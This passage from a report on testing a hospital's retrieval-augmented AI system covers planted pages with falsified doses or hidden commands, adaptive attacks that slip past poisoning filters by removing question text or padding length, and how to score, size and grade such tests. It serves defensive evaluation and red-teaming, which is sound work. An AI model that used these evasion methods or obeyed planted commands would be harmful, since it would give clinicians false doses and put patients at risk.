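| 9. Retest when documents, parser or models change | Ordinary software practice; the choice of tests for each change is a proposal |

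### From the decision to the planted page

The hospital starts by listing the decisions that depend on the system's answers. For each one, it records the worst plausible error, who would act on it and what might stop them. For example, the system could give the maximum dose in severe kidney disease as 25 mg instead of 2.5 mg. The doctor would prescribe that dose, and the pharmacy might catch the error. Lee and colleagues rate the harm in each reply from 0 to 4, and the hospital could adapt that scale for its list.

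Next, the hospital describes the attackers. Nouyep and colleagues filter their catalogue of risks by six properties of the system, including its network exposure and the source of its documents. This helps with choosing attackers, but the hospital must also specify how many files each attacker can add, whether they can change existing ones, what they know about the models, and whether they can ask the system questions to check if their page worked. A drug supplier might add one leaflet and know the exact question, while an employee might be able to overwrite the guideline. These attackers need separate tests because averaging their success rates would not show how often either one succeeds.

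The test without an attack should use the complete system. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) compared 11 language models with and without retrieval and found that a safe model given safe documents can still produce an unsafe answer. Testing the model alone would miss such failures. The hospital should also run the generator with the correct page supplied, as the document benchmarks do, to separate reading errors from search errors.

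Developers need to keep the test questions away from anyone who tunes the system. Yang and colleagues took their queries and their knowledge base from separate parts of each dataset, so the system could not retrieve the query image itself. A document test can't separate the two this way because the knowledge base has to contain the guideline with the answer, so developers can withhold only the questions.

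The tester should run the attack in an isolated copy of the knowledge base with its own index. Planting false doses in the live system would put patients at risk, and deleting them afterwards might leave their vectors behind. The copy should contain old editions, near-duplicates and poor scans, because a planted page has to compete with them in practice. The tester should upload each planted PDF by the normal route, so that it passes through the same parser, compression and checks as any other file.

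*SafeRAG* found that attacks were weakest when the researchers put the attack text into the knowledge base, stronger when they added it to the retrieved passages, and strongest when they added it after filtering. Half of the passages in the default tests came from the attacker. That proportion is useful for comparing components but would overstate the risk posed by a single supplier leaflet.

For the hospital, the most important planted page would be its own dosing table with one digit changed. The hospital could make one version with a tenfold error and another with a doubled dose, and test each with and without the genuine guideline present. It should also plant pages with a hidden command, pages with a visible command in small print, and pages with pixels altered so that the retriever selects them. Attempts to extract confidential pages don't need a planted file, but testers should be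 able to ask several questions in a row, adapting each to the last reply.

### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and looks for a way around it, instead of using one fixed attack against every defence. According to Xu and colleagues, few defences have been tested against adaptive attackers, and RobustRAG is one of the exceptions. *CamoDocs* (2026) found that existing defences can fail under adaptive poisoning.

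A filter may do well against a fixed attack because it has learned a quirk of the test. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, examined 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. In at least eight, every planted text contained the target question word for word, as in the black-box attack by Zou and colleagues. In five others, the planted texts were recognisable by their repetition or length. A filter could find many of these texts without recognising anything false in them.

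Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from the original attack's texts and changed nothing else. The retriever still returned 93% of the texts for their target questions, but RAGuard, a filter that uses perplexity and similarity, missed 76.3%, up from 19.1% before the change. In another test, they padded planted medical texts with shuffled words to match the length of genuine ones. TrustRAG's clustering filter caught every planted text before the padding but missed 82.7% afterwards.

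Detection also depended on the source of the planted text. A simple perplexity filter missed all of the original attack's texts on Natural Questions but only 6.2% of the medical texts that Kumar and Sahaym generated from the same template. A hospital that writes its own planted pages should therefore use several methods and authors. The study covers only four text collections, so it doesn't show how filters for page images would behave, but they could have similar weaknesses. For example, if every forged page in a test came from the same PDF editor, a filter could learn to recognise the editor.

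### Scoring the attack and the defence

For every question, the tester should record whether the retriever returned the planted page and whether the system gave the right answer, the attacker's answer, another wrong answer or none. The tester can calculate all three success rates from this record. In one test of Vis-Poison, Liang and colleagues selected 180 cases in which the forged picture had already ranked first, so their results don't measure the end-to-end success rate.

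Combined scores can hide what went wrong. *SafeRAG* scores retrieval as

(recall of genuine passages + 1 − recall of planted passages) / 2

A retriever that finds every genuine passage and every planted one scores (1 + 1 − 1) / 2, or 0.5, the same as a retriever that finds nothing. The first gives the model false evidence alongside the truth, while the second gives it no evidence, so evaluations should report the retrieval rates for genuine and planted passages separately.

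Testers then run the same questions through the system with its defences on, with and without the planted pages. This completes the four measurements that *Prevented is Not Protected* proposes. Twelve of the 21 evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym examined gave no false-alarm rate at the threshold the defence used. In Kumar and Sahaym's own tests, TrustRAG's clustering filter removed 24.4% of genuine texts. A filter that looks for contradictions removed 42.0% and took about seven seconds per question on a desktop processor. Another filter, designed to remove 1%, removed 10.3%.

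If a filter removes 24.4% of genuine pages and the maximum dose appears on only one page, the system could lose the answer to about a quarter of dosing questions. Testers who count only blocked attacks would not detect this loss.

Many studies instead report AUROC, which is the chance that a filter rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the padded medical texts, a filter that Kumar and Sahaym trained scored 0.953 but missed 98.6% of planted texts at its original threshold. With the threshold changed to remove 5% of genuine texts, it missed 32.1%. The filter still ranked most planted texts as more suspicious than genuine ones, but its original threshold was poorly chosen, so an operator has to test a filter at the threshold it will use.

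Results from different studies are hard to compare because the attackers have different knowledge and budgets. Xu and colleagues propose a standard card that lists the attacker's knowledge and budget, the system's configuration, whether the attacks were adaptive, the effect on usefulness and speed, and the statistical uncertainty. A hospital could ask suppliers to complete one, but the card does not include software to run the tests.

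### How many questions a test needs

A test in which no attack succeeds does not prove that the success rate is zero. If each attack succeeds with probability p and the queries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in n queries is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails in all 20 test queries, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or 13.9%. An attack with that success rate would still fail in all 20 queries in one test out of 20.

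| Queries without a success | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

If no attack succeeds in a large test, dividing 3 by the number of queries gives nearly the same answer. Kumar and Sahaym report that 11 of the 21 defence evaluations used 100 target questions per dataset. Even if no attack succeeds on 100 questions, the test can't show that the success rate is below 1%. Shereen and colleagues tested their universal attack on page images with only 20 questions in the AI collection, and running it from five starting images didn't increase the number of questions.

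The number of queries needed to show an attack success rate below 1% with 95% confidence rises to 473 if one attack succeeds and 628 if two do. The tester should choose the number of queries and the number of allowed successes before testing, because adding queries after each failed test until the system passes would invalidate the confidence level.

A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the true success rate is 0.5%, the chance of no success in 299 queries is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is about 74%. A hospital that wants to accept good systems more reliably needs a larger test that allows a few successes.

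An attack that fails on one wording of a question will probably fail on the others, so ten wordings don't count as ten independent queries. Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of queries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wordings and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten wordings and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 299 queries count as about 54 and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5.4%. The correction is rough because testers can't estimate ρ from a test in which no attack succeeds. It is safer to count each dosing table once, however many ways the tester asks about it.

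The limit also applies only to the attack and the kind of question in the test. If altered digits fail on 299 dosing questions, hidden commands might still work, and so might altered digits in a laboratory table. Attackers also don't pick questions at random. An attack with an average success rate of 0.5% might work every time on one question in 200, and an attacker who can practise on a similar system will choose that question. The tester should therefore examine each successful attack, and test all of the most dangerous questions instead of a sample.

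### Equal accuracy and unequal harm

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions, 100 of which are about doses. Both are 95% accurate.

| Result | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 900 general questions | 48 | 10 |
| Errors on 100 dosage questions | 2 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on dosage questions | 98% | 60% |
| Weighted harm, if a dosage error counts as 20 | 88 | 810 |

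The hospital should clearly prefer system A, even though both systems have the same overall accuracy. Harm-weighted scoring captures the difference by giving each error a weight for its severity and adding up the weights. If a general error counts as 1 and a dosage error as w, system A scores 48 + 2w and system B scores 10 + 40w. B is worse for any w above 1, so the hospital can compare these two systems without agreeing on exactly how much worse a dosage error is.

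Other comparisons will depend on the weight given to each category of error. Clinicians should set the weights before anyone sees the results, and the tester should check whether other reasonable weights would reverse the ranking. A large reduction in trivial errors can also outweigh a fatal error in the weighted total, so the hospital needs a separate limit for the most serious category.

Lee and colleagues use severity thresholds instead of weights. Among replies to attacked cases, they report the share with a severity of at least 2 (the attack success rate) and the share with a severity of at least 3 (the clinical harm event rate). Defenses that reduced the attack success rate didn't always reduce the clinical harm event rate. Harmful replies were more often only moderately severe when the malicious command was in a document than when it was in the user's question. The attack success rate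 alone would not have shown this difference.

### How often the system should refuse

A system can make fewer errors by declining to answer when it is unsure, but this lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers. The table uses invented numbers for a system that withholds its least certain answers. Each refusal has a penalty of 1 because the doctor has to look up the dose.

| Policy for 1,000 questions | Coverage | Wrong answers | Accuracy when it answers | Total cost, error = 20 | Total cost, error = 10 |
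|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 50 | 95.0% | 1,000 | 500 |
| Withhold 100 answers | 90% | 20 | 97.8% | 500 | 300 |
| Withhold 300 answers | 70% | 5 | 99.3% | 400 | 350 |

Withholding 300 answers is best if an error does 20 times as much harm as a refusal, but withholding 100 is better if it does 10 times as much. In general, the system should withhold an answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the harm of a refusal divided by the harm of an error. This threshold is 5% in the first case and 10% in the second. A hospital could set a lower threshold for questions about doses than for questions about visiting hours.

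This works only if the system's confidence reflects its real chance of error. In URAG, a benchmark by Tran and colleagues, greater accuracy usually went with less uncertainty, but noisy retrieval could break this relationship and leave models confidently wrong. The hospital must therefore check its threshold with planted and damaged pages as well as clean ones. It should also report coverage under attack, since a fake safety warning that made the system refuse every question would produce no wrong answers.

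### When a model grades the answers

Even a modest test of 299 questions produces 3,588 answers when each question is run under five kinds of attack and without an attack, with defences both on and off. Testers often use a language model to grade the answers, but its error rate can be higher than the rates they want to measure.

In *SafeRAG*, the grades agreed with human judgements about 90–100% of the time, depending on the attack and the measure. Those tasks mostly involved matching replies to fixed options or keywords. Judging clinical harm is harder. Lee and colleagues checked their grading with two clinicians on 300 responses and report a kappa of 0.62. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

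κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.62 means they agree on 81% of cases. This level of agreement may be enough to compare models but not to certify that serious harm occurs in fewer than 1% of answers.

The grader in *MPIB*, Qwen-2.5-72B, also found only 75% of high-severity cases in the set used to select it. If a grader misses a quarter of successful attacks, finding no successes in 299 queries gives an upper limit of about 1.3% instead of 1%, and showing a rate below 1% would take 398 queries. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of safe answers would add about six false successes in 299 queries even if no attack worked. Experts should therefore check every flagged answer and a random sample of the others.

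A grader's formatting errors can also distort the results. In the main *MPIB* runs, 27.2% of the 8,515 grades for attacked cases didn't follow the required format, although the grader had made no such errors on the 150 cases used to choose it. Lee and colleagues counted all of these as unsafe in their headline rates, which is cautious but may overstate the harm. They also report rates that exclude the invalid grades.

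A model used as a grader can make the same mistakes as the system it judges. In *SafeRAG*, DeepSeek drafted the questions, wrote some of the attack texts, graded the replies and was one of the generators tested. In *MPIB*, Qwen-2.5-72B helped filter the cases, graded the replies and was one of the 13 models tested. If a model that grades its own answers misinterprets a medical term, it may give a wrong answer and mark it correct.

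A second grading model helps find unstable grades but can't establish which grade is right. Qwen-2.5-72B's grades for whether a reply to a poisoned document was seriously harmful matched Llama-3.1-70B's in 78.5% of cases and the smaller Qwen-2.5-32B's in 75.0%. The Llama grades ranked the 13 models on this measure in a similar order to the Qwen-2.5-72B grades (a correlation of 0.86), but the order from the smaller Qwen's grades was much less similar (0.46).

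All graders need a reference answer from the original page. A grader given only misread text or a forged page will accept the wrong dose of 25 mg, just as a groundedness check would. For each dosing question, a pharmacist should read the approved guideline and record the drug, patient group, dose, unit and warnings. A program can compare the numbers directly, so the model only has to judge the wording. The grader shouldn't receive the planted page as ordinary context, because a hidden command on it could influence the grade as well as the answer.

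### Whether reviewers catch the errors

If the hospital relies on doctors to catch wrong answers, it has to test the doctors as well as the software. It could give them realistic cases outside live patient care, mixing correct answers with wrong ones from the attack tests. The doctors should know that they are being tested but not which answers are wrong. The test needs correct answers because a doctor who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Correct answers should also greatly outnumber wrong ones, since doctors who expect half the answers to be wrong will probably check more carefully than they do on a busy ward.

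The test should use the same screen and time limits that doctors have in daily work. It could compare three displays: the answer alone, the answer with the retrieved page, and the answer with a link to the approved guideline. The retrieved page should help doctors notice when the model has misread a table, but it might also make a forged dose more convincing, because the page supports the answer.

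If reviewers catch 27 of 30 wrong answers, the catch rate is 90%, but the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit is only about 76%. The overall rate may also hide a type of error that reviewers often miss, and an attacker who knew this would use that type. For example, if 20 of the wrong answers were tenfold overdoses and reviewers caught them all, they caught only seven of the ten less obvious errors, such as doubled doses.

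For the same reason, the hospital can't estimate how many attacks will get a false answer past reviewers by multiplying the attack's success rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss in general. If 4% of attacks produce a false answer and reviewers miss 10% of all errors, the product is 0.4%. But if the successful attacks mostly produce doubled doses, reviewers would miss 30% of the false answers, and the rate would be 1.2%. To measure the rate, the hospital has to show reviewers the false answers that the attacks produced.

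### Retesting after changes

A test result applies to one combination of documents, parser, retriever, generator and settings. Repeating the full test after every upload would be impractical, so the hospital can decide what to retest based on what changed.

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| New or replaced guideline | Questions on that subject, including whether the old edition still appears |
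| Parser or OCR program | Critical tables, cell by cell, and hidden text |
| Retriever or reranker | Recall on clean pages, planted pages and permission checks |
| Generator or its instructions | Reading of correct pages, false answers, hidden commands and refusals |
| Filter or its threshold | False alarms and adaptive attacks |

A change can also affect later stages, so every retest should include some end-to-end questions. For example, replacing the parser changes the text that the embedding model processes, which may change how pages rank. If a supplier can update a model without notice, the hospital should use a fixed version where the contract allows it and run a short set of critical questions every day to detect changes.

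When the old and new versions answer the same questions, the most useful evidence comes from the questions on which they differ. Suppose that out of 500 questions, 12 answers change from right to wrong and three from wrong to right. Overall accuracy falls by only 1.8 percentage points. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance that at least 12 of the 15 would be for the worse is about 1.8%. The hospital should investigate those 12 before it installs the update, especially if any concern doses.

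A fixed test set becomes less useful as developers correct the failures it reveals. The hospital should keep the old questions to check that those errors don't return, and add new ones that the developers haven't seen. Experts who regularly review a random sample of live answers can find ordinary errors that the test missed. The sample provides little evidence about rare attacks, so the hospital still has to try new attack methods on the isolated copy.
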